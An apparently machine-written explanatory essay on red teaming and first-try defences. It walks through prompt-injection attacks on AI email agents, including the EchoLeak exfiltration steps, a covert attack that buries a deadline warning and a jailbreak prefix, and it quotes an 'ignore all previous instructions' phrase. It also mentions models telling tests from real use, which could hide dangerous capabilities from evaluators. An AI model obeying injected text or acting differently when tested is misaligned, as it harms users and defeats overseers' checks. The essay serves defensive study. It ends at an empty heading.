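# Red teaming, unknown failure modes, and why a defence that must work the first time is harder

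## What is red teaming, and what is an unknown failure mode?

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. The attackers, who may be people or programs, are called the red team, and the people who defend the system are called the blue team. Armed forces used the method first, computer security adopted it from them, and companies that build AI models now use it too.

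Red teaming matters because security has improved mostly through attacks. Somebody breaks a system, and its makers study the break and repair it. A red team breaks the system on purpose, so its makers can learn from the break without a real attack. But the team can report only on the attacks it thought to try, and some defences have to hold the first time anyone attacks them in earnest.

### The vocabulary, in one example

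An AI agent is a language model that can act through software tools as well as write text. An agent with access to a user's email can summarise the inbox, mark messages as read and send replies. Anyone who knows the user's address can send text that the agent may read.

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) built a simulated agent of this sort for *LLMail-Inject* and invited the public to attack it. One email that worked came from "Nate", who wrote like a friend with an angry boss. He asked the reader to send the word "confirmation" to a certain address, using "that cool tool", and promised pizza and beer in return. The agent sent the confirmation, although the simulated user had asked only about the contents of the inbox.

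Nate's email is an example of *prompt injection*, in which an AI system obeys instructions hidden in material it reads. *AutoPI* (2026) divides what the model receives into the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, and data such as emails or web pages. The model should follow the developer's instructions and the user's message, but not any instructions in the data. But all three arrive as text, and nothing in the text reliably marks which parts the model should obey.

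A *jailbreak* is an input with which a user gets a model to do something its makers trained it to refuse. For example, the mailbox's owner attempts a jailbreak by asking the agent to draft a fraudulent letter and to begin its answer with "Sure, here's". The user is the attacker here, not the victim as in Nate's case.

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness or flaw that a malicious actor could exploit. The email agent's vulnerability is that its model fails to keep a stranger's requests apart from its user's. A *failure mode* is a distinct way a system can go wrong. Nate's email is a single instance of the failure mode "the agent sends mail on a stranger's instructions". In the competition, some 29,000 different prompts triggered this failure mode, though the defences detected most of them.

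A *penetration test* is an authorised simulated attack on a computer system. The defenders usually know it is coming, and it produces a list of vulnerabilities. For the email agent, a tester might try to break into the server that stores the messages. A red team in the fuller sense behaves more like an enemy. It picks a goal, such as reading the finance director's mail, and may, without warning anyone, trick an employee to reach it. Many people treat the two terms as synonyms.

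An *adaptive attacker* studies the defence and changes the attack to suit it. A *static test* runs a fixed list of attacks written before anyone knew the defence. Abdelnabi and colleagues told their participants how the defences worked and gave them feedback on every submission. Blunt commands were enough against one of the two models. Against the other, participants needed emails that seemed to belong to the task, and they learned to write them.

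The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which an attack achieves its goal. The rate depends on which attempts are counted. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran an open competition in which 464 people attacked agents built on 13 AI models. They counted 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, or 3.2 percent. But participants asked for a formal ruling only when they thought an attack had a chance, and 12.8 percent of those 67,634 submissions succeeded. Neither figure is the share of the 41 scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded.

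### Three degrees of ignorance

Defenders may fail to foresee an attack because its wording is new, its method is new, or it does a kind of harm they never thought to look for. The email agent can illustrate all three.

The mildest kind of unknown failure is a known kind of attack in new wording. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads its user's mail and files, had a filter for injected instructions that would have caught an email telling Copilot to "ignore all previous instructions". In the EchoLeak attack, the email passed the filter because it read like an ordinary business request to a human colleague. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack step by step. Microsoft had already built a safeguard against this kind of attack but had not seen this instance of it.

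The rest of EchoLeak comes closer to a new kind of attack. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product: a phishing email could make Copilot gather private data and pack it invisibly into a link, and the data left when the user clicked. Microsoft fixed that in July 2024. Six months later researchers at the firm Aim Security found a way to do without the click:

1. The email's instructions made Copilot write sensitive details into a web address controlled by the attacker.
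2. Copilot stripped ordinary links from its answers, so the attack used an alternative notation that the filter did not recognise.
3. The address stood in the answer as an image, and the user's program loads images automatically.
4. A browser rule blocked images from unapproved sites, so the request went by way of a Microsoft Teams service that the rule allowed.

Training employees not to click on suspicious links is a sensible precaution against the 2024 attack but does nothing against EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability in May 2025 and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. Reddy and Gujral think EchoLeak was a new kind of attack, but an engineer could argue that automatic image loading was a familiar leak and that only the combination was new. Any claim to have tested "all the kinds" of attack depends on how finely the testers choose to divide them.

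Dziemian and colleagues give an example of unexpected harm in which an agent checks an inbox for urgent messages. A spoofed marketing email contains instructions to mark a warning about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. No data leaves the mailbox, no message is sent, the agent takes only actions the user allows, and the summary looks normal. A tester who had defined harm as stolen data or unauthorised mail would record a pass, even though the user would miss the deadline. They compared eight earlier test suites for agents and found none that required an attack to stay hidden from the user. Attackers had already used concealment in EchoLeak, where the email included an instruction to Copilot not to mention it.

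An *unknown failure mode* is a failure mode that nobody on the defending side has identified, so that no test or safeguard exists for it. A reworded version of a familiar trick does not qualify. A new method of attack does, and so does an unforeseen harm, which is probably the harder of the two to discover, because even a successful attack leaves the testers looking at something they would not count as a failure. (Any example one can give has, of course, stopped being unknown.)

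### From war games to AI laboratories

The colours come from the Cold War, when American planners used a red side to represent the Soviet Union and a blue side to represent the United States. According to WTOP's *Red teaming, the Cold War-era tactic now used to test cybersecurity defenses* (2026), the US military helped popularise red teaming by having "enemy" teams challenge its strategies.

In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use one computer over communication lines, which also gave strangers a way in. By the 1970s the US government and its contractors were sending "tiger teams" to break into these computers, and the teams succeeded in nearly all the early studies. Hunt (2012), in *US Government Computer Penetration Programs and the Implications for Cyberwar*, credits the Defense Department with driving the development of these methods, which American agencies later used in their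 own attacks.

Eligible Receiver 97, held from 9 to 13 June 1997, was the exercise that changed policy. Slate's *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* (2016) reports that technicians had been detecting frequent intrusions into military networks, but few senior officers cared. So Kenneth Minihan, then director of the National Security Agency (NSA), proposed a real attack as the most dramatic way to show them the problem.

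In the 1997 exercise Eligible Receiver, an NSA red team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's declassified slides, *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, show that the team really broke into Defense Department computers, using commonly available hacker tools, but only simulated attacks on power and telephone systems, based on weaknesses it had assessed. Popular accounts sometimes wrongly say that it seized the power grids of American cities. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, quotes the team's targeting officer, who recalled having the blue team on the run by the third day after doing, by his own estimate, about 30 percent of what his side could have done. As a result of the exercise, the department set up its first joint command for network defence in December 1998, an ancestor of today's US Cyber Command.

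Security Magazine's *Four Days in June*, which draws on interviews with former NSA officials, adds that the exercise uncovered foreign spies already inside the networks. The Joint Chiefs' slides do not mention this, so the claim needs some caution. If it is true, the week's most serious finding was something nobody had been looking for.

In February 1998, within eight months of the exercise, real intruders entered military computers through a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system. Investigators traced the attack to two sixteen-year-olds in California. The Joint Chiefs concluded that the incident, code-named Solar Sunrise, confirmed the exercise's findings, because intrusion detection was still insufficient and the legal questions were still unresolved. The Department of Defense's *ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97-1* had included plans for further red teams to check the solutions.

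*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested applying red teaming to AI, and developers did so. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) observed that companies often advertised new products as having been red-teamed. By then the term still covered the security of a model, but increasingly it also meant provoking the model into undesired or incorrect answers.

### What counts as AI red teaming

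Attacks on AI systems can be written in ordinary language, which makes them harder to filter than older attacks on software. An intruder may attack a badly built website by typing database commands into a form, and the site's owner can stop this by accepting only input in a strict format. Reddy and Gujral point out that free-form language allows no such check, since a legitimate email may contain almost any sentence. In the LLMail-Inject competition, text classifiers recognised only 60 to 68 percent of attacks.

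Chance also affects whether an attack works. A conventional software flaw usually behaves the same way each time, but a language model typically picks its words partly at random, so the same email may fail nine times and work on the tenth. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show that if a study counts an attack as successful when any of many tries works, it will report a higher success rate than a study that allows one try, even with the same model and prompts. They conclude that many comparisons between such rates have no sound basis.

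Someone also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. This is clear when an intruder tries to read a file, but to score a model's answer, the tester needs a *judge*. Chouldechova and colleagues write this as a function J(R; P) that takes a response R and a request P and returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. A judge can be precise and still measure nothing of interest; their example is one that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as a success. Real definitions are contestable too. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a national exercise in which 457 people signed up to attack three language models. Its red-teaming goals included making a meal planner give harmful advice and making a film guide reveal spoilers.

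Security specialists tend to find the use of "red teaming" in AI loose. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of the older discipline and should adopt its methods, including attention to the non-AI parts of a system. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current practice concentrates on how models behave and neglects their effects on society and the applications around them. Kennedy and colleagues argue that in-house teams favour the developer's list of harms over the harms that users would name.

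The email agent example suggests that each camp has seen a real gap. A team that tested only Copilot's language model could have shown that an email can hijack it, but would have missed the link notation, the image loading and the Teams service, all of which an attacker needs to extract data without the user clicking. A traditional penetration tester could examine the agent that buried the deadline warning, find nothing wrong with its permissions, and miss the failure. The definition of red teaming a team adopts therefore determines which failures it can notice.

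### How attacks come to light

Defenders learn of attacks in three main ways. First, they use a red team, either hired or on staff. The Pentagon, for example, could call on the NSA's. Second, they open the system, or a copy of it, to outsiders through a competition or a bounty, which is a standing offer to pay for reported flaws. Dziemian and colleagues offered \$40,000 in competition prizes, and the LLMail-Inject competition drew 839 participants. Third, they study what a real attack leaves behind, as in Solar Sunrise. EchoLeak is closest to the second way, because researchers whom Microsoft had not hired found the flaw and reported it privately.

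A *first-try defence* is one that must hold the first time anyone attacks it in earnest, with no earlier real attack to learn from. Red teams and competitions have not tested the real thing either, because the system, the adversary or the stakes do not yet exist in their real form. People can and should rehearse on a stand-in, but it differs from the original in ways that are hard to judge beforehand. In 1997 the NSA team broke into real computers but only simulated its attack on the power supply. Dziemian and colleagues showed attackers the whole preceding conversation, which few real attackers would see, but allowed them only one turn, whereas a real attacker could send a second email. Bengio and colleagues also report that AI models now more often distinguish a test from actual use, so that a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

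## How does security learn from the attacks it sees?

When developers fix a flaw after an attack, how much safer the program becomes depends on how well they fix it and how many other flaws remain.

### One flaw, from attack to repair

A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix. In 2021 attackers used one in the part of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, that manages memory for the screen. The fix left part of the flaw open, so attackers were able to use another zero-day in the same component in the first half of 2022. Stone (2022), a researcher on Google's zero-day team, Project Zero, describes both attacks and sets out the work that should follow the discovery of any zero-day.

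First, somebody has to notice the attack. Stone calls this the failure case for an attacker, who may have spent a long time learning how the component works and building a method of attack. A thorough repair forces the attacker to start again from the beginning.

Investigators then reconstruct the attack from the *exploit*, the program or input that takes advantage of the flaw. They want to know what the flaw let the attacker do, such as overwrite memory, and how the attacker used that ability. Software makers often neglect this step and fix only the flaw, so the attacker can use the same technique with the next one. Stone adds that people who capture exploits will have to share them more readily, since nobody can study an exploit without a copy.

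The next step is to find the root cause. The iOS flaw was a buffer overflow, which happens when a program writes outside a buffer, the stretch of memory it has set aside for some data. In this case the program used a size without checking that it was within the permitted range.

The repair checked that the size was below a maximum, but not that it was above a minimum. Suppose a program can safely handle sizes from 1 to 100, and its maker adds a rule that rejects anything above 100. The rule stops an attacker who sends 5,000 but accepts minus 5, which the program also can't handle safely.

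A search for *variants*, new attacks on the same underlying flaw, might have caught this. The searchers look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code, and they check the proposed fix against the root cause as well as the exploit that was found. Stone encourages makers to show their planned fix to whoever reported the flaw, so that a second person can look for gaps like the one attackers found in the iOS case.

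The last step is to make the whole class of mistake impossible. In *Security Mindset*, a tester who has worked in computer security since 2000 gives the example of buffer overflows, which disappeared from web applications once developers no longer had access to the functions that manage memory directly. The language checks sizes itself, so developers cannot forget to do it. But after years of looking, the tester had found remedies of this sort for only about 80 percent of web application vulnerabilities.

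### What happens when the makers skip a step

Other zero-days of early 2022 show what can follow from each omission. In the Windows component win32k, Microsoft had blocked the route that a known exploit took but had not fixed the root cause, and attackers reached the same flaw by another route. Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is built, had a similar history in the code that handles access to an object's properties. Stone traces a related flaw there to 2016 and zero-days to 2021 and 2022. The fix for the 2022 zero-day was incomplete and needed a further fix.

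Developers can also undo a good repair by accident. The developers of WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, fixed a flaw in 2013 and reintroduced it in 2016, and attackers were using it by 2022. The usual protection is a regression test, which automatically repeats the old attack whenever somebody changes the code. The test takes little effort to run once it exists, and Stone says regression tests and more thorough patching could have prevented at least half of the zero-days she reviewed.

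A fix protects users only once it reaches their devices. Beer (2022), also at Project Zero, described flaws in the Mali graphics processor that its maker had already fixed. Phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo were still vulnerable because the phone makers had not yet passed on the fixes, even though the flaws were public by then.

*Security Mindset* gives the clearest example of a root cause left unfixed. Its author tested the same organisation every year and each time reported the same cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker plant code in a web page for other visitors' browsers to run. The organisation should have encoded the page's output so that browsers would display the planted code as harmless text. Instead, it wrote ever more complicated filters that blocked only the exact strings the tester had used the year before.

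The same author has some sympathy for such lists, though. The software industry needed many bad fixes for cross-site scripting before people understood what a good one looked like. So people may still learn from failed patches, if somebody eventually compares the failures to find what they have in common.

### The objection to "penetrate and patch"

Specialists doubted the value of this loop as early as the 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, because separate machines and extra clearances were expensive. It asked a panel of experts whether anyone could make this safe when a user might try to take control of the machine. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported the panel's conclusion that no available system came close and that attacking and repairing the existing ones would not make them safe.

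Anderson objected to the government's tiger teams because he thought their results depended too much on who was in the team. If a team found flaws and the makers repaired them, nobody could be sure that it had found them all. If a team found no flaws, the system's security was still unknown, though at the time Anderson knew of no tiger team that had failed to find any.

Anderson also explained why the flaws kept appearing. Designers had assumed that users were honest, so they built controls to contain accidents. Later engineers added protections piecemeal, without stating what the whole system had to enforce, so they couldn't tell whether they had protected every part that needed it. He wanted designers to start with a precise model of the security rules and derive the mechanisms from it. A reviewer could then check the system against the model instead of waiting for someone to break in.

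Multics was a harder test of the argument, because its designers had cared about security from the start. It was a time-sharing system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that Honeywell sold commercially. Two Air Force officers, Karger and Schell, looked for vulnerabilities in it between March 1972 and June 1973. They found some and reported them in *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974). Schell had also managed the Anderson study for the Air Force.

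MIT kept a list of such holes. In February 1974 the computer scientist Jerome Saltzer sent nineteen colleagues, including Schell, *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes* (Saltzer, 1974). He explained that it contained every reported problem that he or a colleague had verified and MIT had not yet fixed. This was a well-run process for fixing holes, but Anderson's objection applies to it in full, because the list could not include a hole that nobody had reported.

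Multics also shows how well this loop can work. One exploit against the early machines abused the way programs passed data to more privileged parts of the system. Saltzer and his colleague Michael Schroeder responded by proposing that the hardware check this data. Honeywell built the check into its next model, and engineers also removed many related software bugs. Nobody ever discovered a back door in a Multics system on the new hardware. This is encouraging, but by Anderson's reasoning it doesn't prove that there were none.

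Later experience mostly proved him right. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* reports that early security work followed a "penetrate and patch" approach, and that in most cases the work never ended. New flaws kept appearing, some repairs introduced flaws of their own, and analysts could not repair some of the flaws they found because the system depended on them to operate. Nearly three decades after their Multics evaluation, Karger and Schell thought it relevant enough to current systems to reprint it with a commentary in *Thirty Years Later*.

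### When it makes sense to wait for the attack

Anderson showed that patching cannot prove a system secure, but patching may still be a sensible way to spend money. Böhme and Moore (2010) built a model, the *iterated weakest link*, to work out when it is. A defender protects something valuable against several threats and can block each one by paying for a matching defence. The defender knows what the defences cost but has only a rough idea of how much each attack would cost the attacker. The attacker knows the exact cost of each attack, picks the cheapest one still open, and attacks only if it would be profitable. In the next round, the defender may add defences.

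The numerical example has 25 threats. The defender expects the cheapest attack to cost the attacker \$15,000 and each further one \$1,000 more than the last. A successful attack costs the defender \$25,000. A defender whose estimates are exactly right buys defences against the 11 cheapest attacks. The next attack would cost \$26,000. If the attacker gains what the defender loses, that is more than the attack could bring in, so the attacks stop.

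The model represents the errors in real estimates as a random deviation with spread σ. The table gives the best policy for different values of σ, first for a defender who must buy all defences at the start and then for one who can add more after each attack.

| Uncertainty (σ) | Defences bought, one chance only | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at first, more allowed later | Rounds with an attack |
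|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

A defender who has one chance buys an extra defence to be safe when there is a little uncertainty, but buys nothing when there is a lot, because any of the 25 attacks might be the cheap one and blocking enough of them would cost more than it saves. A defender who can return later buys a few defences, watches which attacks come, and blocks those. At σ = 1, this defender suffers more attacks than the defender with one chance but earns a better return on spending, 52.8 percent against 31.2 percent. Böhme and Moore conclude that some of the breaches in the news may be side effects of a reasonable policy rather than evidence of incompetence.

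In a smaller, invented case, a shop has ten possible gaps in its security. Two of them are worth an attacker's effort, but the shop does not know which two. Closing a gap has a one-time cost of \$4,000. Once a year for five years, an attacker uses one of the two worthwhile gaps if either is still open, and each attack costs the shop \$10,000.

| Policy | Repairs | Losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
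| Close all ten gaps at the start | \$40,000 | \$0 | \$40,000 |
| Wait, and close each gap after an attack | \$8,000 | \$20,000 | \$28,000 |
| Never close any | \$0 | \$50,000 | \$50,000 |

Waiting is cheaper because eight of the ten repairs would have been unnecessary. In general, let *p* be the chance that a given gap is worth attacking, *c* the cost of closing it and *L* the loss from one attack. Closing the gap in advance costs *c*. Leaving it open costs *p*(*L* + *c*) on average, because with probability *p* the shop suffers one attack and then pays for the repair anyway. In the example, leaving a gap open costs an average of 0.2 × \$14,000, or \$2,800, which is less than the \$4,000 cost of closing it in advance.

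Waiting loses its advantage as the loss per attack grows. At \$16,000 per attack, waiting and closing everything cost the same. At \$30,000, waiting costs \$68,000, compared with \$40,000 for closing everything. If a single attack would bankrupt the shop, the average cost doesn't matter, because the shop would close before it could use what it learned.

Waiting depends on good detection as much as on cheap repair. A shop that notices none of the attacks loses \$50,000, the same as if it never repaired anything. If it notices half of them, its expected bill is over \$42,000, which is more than it would have cost to close all ten gaps at the start.

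British banks went through several rounds of attack and defence over payment cards, in which each defence worked but led criminals to look elsewhere. Böhme and Moore recount that when the banks replaced signatures with chips and PINs, fraud in shops fell as expected. But criminals adapted faster than the banks had foreseen. They kept cloning British cards and used them at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and fraud over the phone and internet rose far above the forecast. Many banks then started issuing devices that check a PIN for online payments.

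*The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to the period before a product's release, when careful engineering can reduce the defender's uncertainty and make attacks more expensive. If a red team's review could identify the two dangerous gaps before the shop opened, the shop would spend \$8,000 on repairs and lose nothing, so it should be willing to pay up to \$20,000 for the review.

### Do the flaws run out?

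Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for evidence that a program gets safer with age, as it should if it contains a limited number of flaws and each repair leaves fewer for attackers. He could not establish this effect, and his data did not rule out that people go on finding flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate for many years. That would undermine the usual reason for looking for flaws. Finding and publishing a flaw helps defenders if attackers would otherwise have found it themselves. If the supply is practically endless, attackers would probably have found a different one, and publication mainly helps them against users who have not installed the repair.

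Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, tested the question on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. They followed fifteen versions over seven and a half years and separated the code present at the start, which they called foundational, from code added later. Foundational code still made up 61 percent of the final version and accounted for 62 percent of the reported vulnerabilities. They found strong statistical evidence that the rate of new reports in foundational code fell over time, but it fell slowly. The median foundational vulnerability survived for at least 2.6 years after the study began.

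In the newer code, Ozment and Schechter counted between zero and about one reported vulnerability per 30,000 lines, depending on the version. They expected these figures to rise as people found more. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both programs became more secure, but today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. This suggests that the improvement came from fixing vulnerabilities, and that every new feature adds more of them.

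These studies can count only the flaws that people report, and reports depend on how hard people look. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, the project behind Firefox, and found that the number of people committing repairs rose and fell in proportion to the number of repairs. A year with few repairs could therefore mean that few flaws remained or that few people were working on them. OpenBSD is also a favourable case, given its developers' habits. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that old code gets safer over years if people keep examining it and otherwise leave it alone.

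Many of the zero-days that attackers used in 2022 were variants of earlier vulnerabilities. By 15 June, defenders had detected and disclosed 18 zero-days in use that year. Stone found that at least nine were variants of vulnerabilities that makers had already patched, and four of the nine were variants of zero-days from 2021. The share for the whole year was somewhat lower, at 17 of 41, according to Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild*. The Record's *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities* reports that more than 20 percent of the year's total were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in 2020 or 2021.

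Stone uses "variant" broadly, to cover bugs left by incomplete repairs, bugs that returned when somebody undid a repair, and the same bug in a different part of a system. The sample may also favour variants, because defenders are more likely to recognise an attack that resembles one they have studied. Even so, the figures suggest that bad repairs left attackers with a good part of their supply of zero-days. Better repairs could have prevented only some of these, since 24 of the 41 zero-days had no known predecessor.

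The full-year review also contained some evidence against Rescorla's worry. Stone reported that different attackers more often used the same vulnerability, and that researchers more often reported flaws that attackers turned out to be using already. If attackers and researchers keep finding the same flaws, the supply of findable flaws cannot be endless, and a repair that stops one attacker will often stop another.

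### What AI has done to the search

In 2026, AI models began to find software flaws in large numbers. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found large batches of them in Firefox. OpenAI's tool Codex Security independently identified the vulnerable code behind four of six flaws in dnsmasq, a small program that handles address lookups on many home networks. A single release later fixed all six.

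Firefox is one of the two programs that Shi and colleagues had found to be getting more secure. Both findings can be true, because the earlier decline in reports reflected what people could find with the methods they had, and a new method can find flaws that the old ones missed. For the same reason, the size of a first batch is a poor guide to how many flaws remain. Running the same model over the same code again after the repairs would be more informative. If each batch is smaller than the last, the model is running out of flaws it can find, though a better model might find another batch.

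Maintainers could plausibly find every flaw in a fixed body of code, because the number of flaws is finite and a machine can search all of the code repeatedly. But Firefox's developers constantly add code, so the number of flaws falls only if they find and repair them faster than they write new ones. *Security Mindset*, written before these results, guessed that only a few substantial programs could go a year without a payout if their makers offered a million dollars per bug. Automated search may improve those odds, but someone still has to find the root cause of each flaw, write a repair that covers it, and get the repair to users.

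Attackers can use such tools too. The dnsmasq overlap suggests that a model and other searchers often find the same flaws, so defenders urgently need to find them first. A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and a model that can find bugs in a million lines of code can presumably find one in the twenty lines the patch changed. The delay Beer described on Android phones becomes more dangerous as finding flaws from patches gets easier.

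### Who pays for the lesson

When defenders learn from a real attack, someone has already been harmed. In the shop example, the same business suffers the loss and benefits from the repair, but in practice these are often different people. Böhme and Moore point out that their model counts only the defender's private costs. Waiting to see which attacks occur may make financial sense for a company even when those attacks harm its customers. *Security Mindset* cites the retailer TJX, which suffered one of the largest data breaches on record and paid millions of dollars in fines, but whose share price soon recovered.

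Attackers also control much of what defenders learn. An exploit keeps its value only while it stays secret, so attackers have a strong incentive to use it sparingly and cover their tracks. Stone's count of 18 zero-days includes only those that somebody detected and disclosed, and nobody knows how many others were in use. This makes a fall in the count hard to interpret. Detected zero-days against browsers dropped from 26 in 2021 to 15 in 2022, and Security Affairs lists browser makers' work to prevent exploitation among the main reasons. The count would also have dropped if attackers had moved to other targets or become better at hiding.

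## Why must a defender close every gap when an attacker needs one?

Early on 12 October 1984, a bomb exploded in the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was staying for her party's conference. She survived. Hansard (1984) records the Home Secretary telling parliament that the bomb was meant to kill most of the Cabinet. Later that day the Irish Republican Army (IRA) issued a statement aimed at Thatcher: "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always" (Irish Examiner, *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*).

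Dowd (2021) gives the computer security version in *Security Technology Arms Race 2021*, saying that defence has to be right all the time and offence just once. The slogan combines two claims, that a system has many possible gaps at any one moment and that an attacker can make many attempts over time.

### The arithmetic of one gap

Suppose a system has N places where an attacker might get in, and the defender leaves each of them open with probability *q*, independently of the others. The defender has closed all of them with probability (1 − *q*)^N. The chance that at least one is open is therefore

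1 − (1 − *q*)^N.

If a defender has 100 possible gaps and is 99 percent confident that each is closed, the chance that at least one is open is about 63 percent. With 1,000 gaps, at least one is almost certain to be open. To reduce the chance to 5 percent with 100 gaps, the defender needs to be 99.95 percent sure of each. The same calculation applies to repeated attempts, so a guard who stops 99 intruders in 100 has a 63 percent chance of missing at least one of the next hundred.

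The formula somewhat overstates the risk if the gaps have a common cause. If one engineer wrote all 100 checks, and either understood the rules or didn't, the gaps will tend to be open together or closed together. If they always are, the chance that any is open falls to 1 percent.

An open gap also does no harm until an attacker finds it. A defender with far more money and staff than the attacker might hope to find it first.

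### Paddy and Brian

Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), invented an example to show why this hope usually fails. (He is not the Anderson who reported to the US Air Force in 1972, though he starts from that report's objection to "penetrate and patch".) In the example, Paddy works for the IRA and wants to steal a list of informers from a British Army computer. His day job leaves him only 1,000 hours a year to test the software for bugs. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which give him 10 million hours of testing a year. The software has a million bugs, and each would take an average of a billion hours of testing to find.

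If a million bugs each appear once in a billion hours of testing, testers find an average of one bug per thousand hours. Paddy, the attacker, tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. Brian, the defender, tests for 10 million hours and finds 10,000. That is 1 percent of the total, so there is only about a 1 percent chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug. The paper gives these figures as 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, but Brian would need ten times as many hours to find that many. The correction strengthens the argument because it makes Brian less likely to have found the bug Paddy will use.

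After ten years, Paddy has found about ten bugs and Brian has found some 95,000, but the chance that Brian has found any particular one of Paddy's is still under 10 percent. Brian would need 69 years to have an even chance of finding the bug that Paddy found in the first year.

More generally, let *M* be the average number of hours needed to find a given bug, *a* the attacker's hours and *d* the defender's. The number of bugs that the attacker knows and the defender does not is, on average,

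N × (1 − e^(−*a*/*M*)) × e^(−*d*/*M*).

In the example, this comes to 0.99, so Brian's 10 million hours have reduced the number of bugs Paddy can expect to find in the year from 1 to only 0.99. The last factor stays close to 1 until the defender's hours approach *M*, which is a billion here, no matter how little the attacker works.

Anderson considered what might reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1 percent of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs about a hundred volunteers to find one a year. That is still a small effort compared with Brian's, and Brian is no more likely than before to have found the same bug. If a single repair, such as a new compiler, removes half of the dangerous bugs, Paddy finds them half as often, but he can wait. A more promising approach is to make the part of the system that enforces security so small that testers can find every bug in it. Anderson doubted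 that software makers would do this soon, because it would make applications harder to write and drive away the developers they wanted to attract.

Some people who could help Brian have reasons not to. An American intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in Windows can report it and protect 250 million Americans, or keep it secret and use it against a larger number of foreigners. Its staff get credit for successful operations, but their superiors may never learn of the attacks that reporting the flaw would have prevented.

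The weakest assumption in the example is that Paddy and Brian search at random among bugs that are all equally hard to find. People with similar tools tend to find the same bugs, as the AI searches of dnsmasq suggested, and any such overlap helps Brian.

### What else favours the attacker

Paddy's only advantage over Brian was that he needed only one bug. Real attackers usually have other advantages. The defender has to build first, and an attacker can then study the result, or buy a copy of the software and practise on it. Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) also lists the freedom to choose the victim, the moment and the goal. A criminal willing to rob any one of a thousand companies needs only one of them to be careless. The companies also have to keep operating while they defend themselves. Dowd imagines a manager who asks for a security check of several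 million lines of code with no downtime.

An attacker may also face few consequences for failing. The man who planted the Brighton bomb went to prison, but someone who sends a malicious email from another country can usually send another one tomorrow. Dowd includes poor detection and the low risk of consequences in what he calls a "perfect storm" for offence.

How much a second attempt helps an attacker depends on how much it differs from the first. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) points out that a computer worm repeats the same attack, so its attempts against a given target typically all fail or all succeed. Attacks on language models are a partial exception, since the same text may fail at first and work later.

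AI could also make varied attempts easier. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that most defenders have relied on "attacker scarcity": skilled attackers were too few and too busy to seriously pressure many targets at once. It argues that AI models may be ending this scarcity. Irregular is a security company with an interest in that conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible. If the argument is right, N in the formula grows for every organisation, including those that skilled attackers used to ignore.

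### Walls and weakest links

An attacker who can choose where to strike will choose the weakest place, and different people often look after different places. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that a community's protection may equal the smallest or the largest contribution its members make, rather than the sum.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses a city's walls to distinguish three cases. If a wall's strength depends on everyone's combined work, the city's safety depends on *total effort*. If the wall varies in height and the enemy climbs over the lowest stretch, safety depends on the *weakest link*. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the *best shot*.

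These rules create different incentives. Imagine three builders who value the city's safety differently. Working alone, one would stop when the chance of failure had fallen to 1 percent, another at 10 percent and the last at 50 percent. Under total effort, the builder who values safety most does all the work, the other two benefit without working, and the chance of failure is 1 percent. In the weakest-link case, the chance of failure is at least 50 percent, because nobody gains by building higher than the lowest stretch.

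Varian concludes that as the number of people grows, systems become more reliable if they depend on total effort and less reliable if they depend on the weakest link, because a new builder may be keener or lazier than anyone before. A large company depends on its weakest link when any employee can let an intruder in by opening the wrong attachment. Hiring additional careful people does not make up for the careless ones. Varian's remedy is a legal standard of care, under which anyone who falls short pays for the damage.

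### The intruder's dilemma

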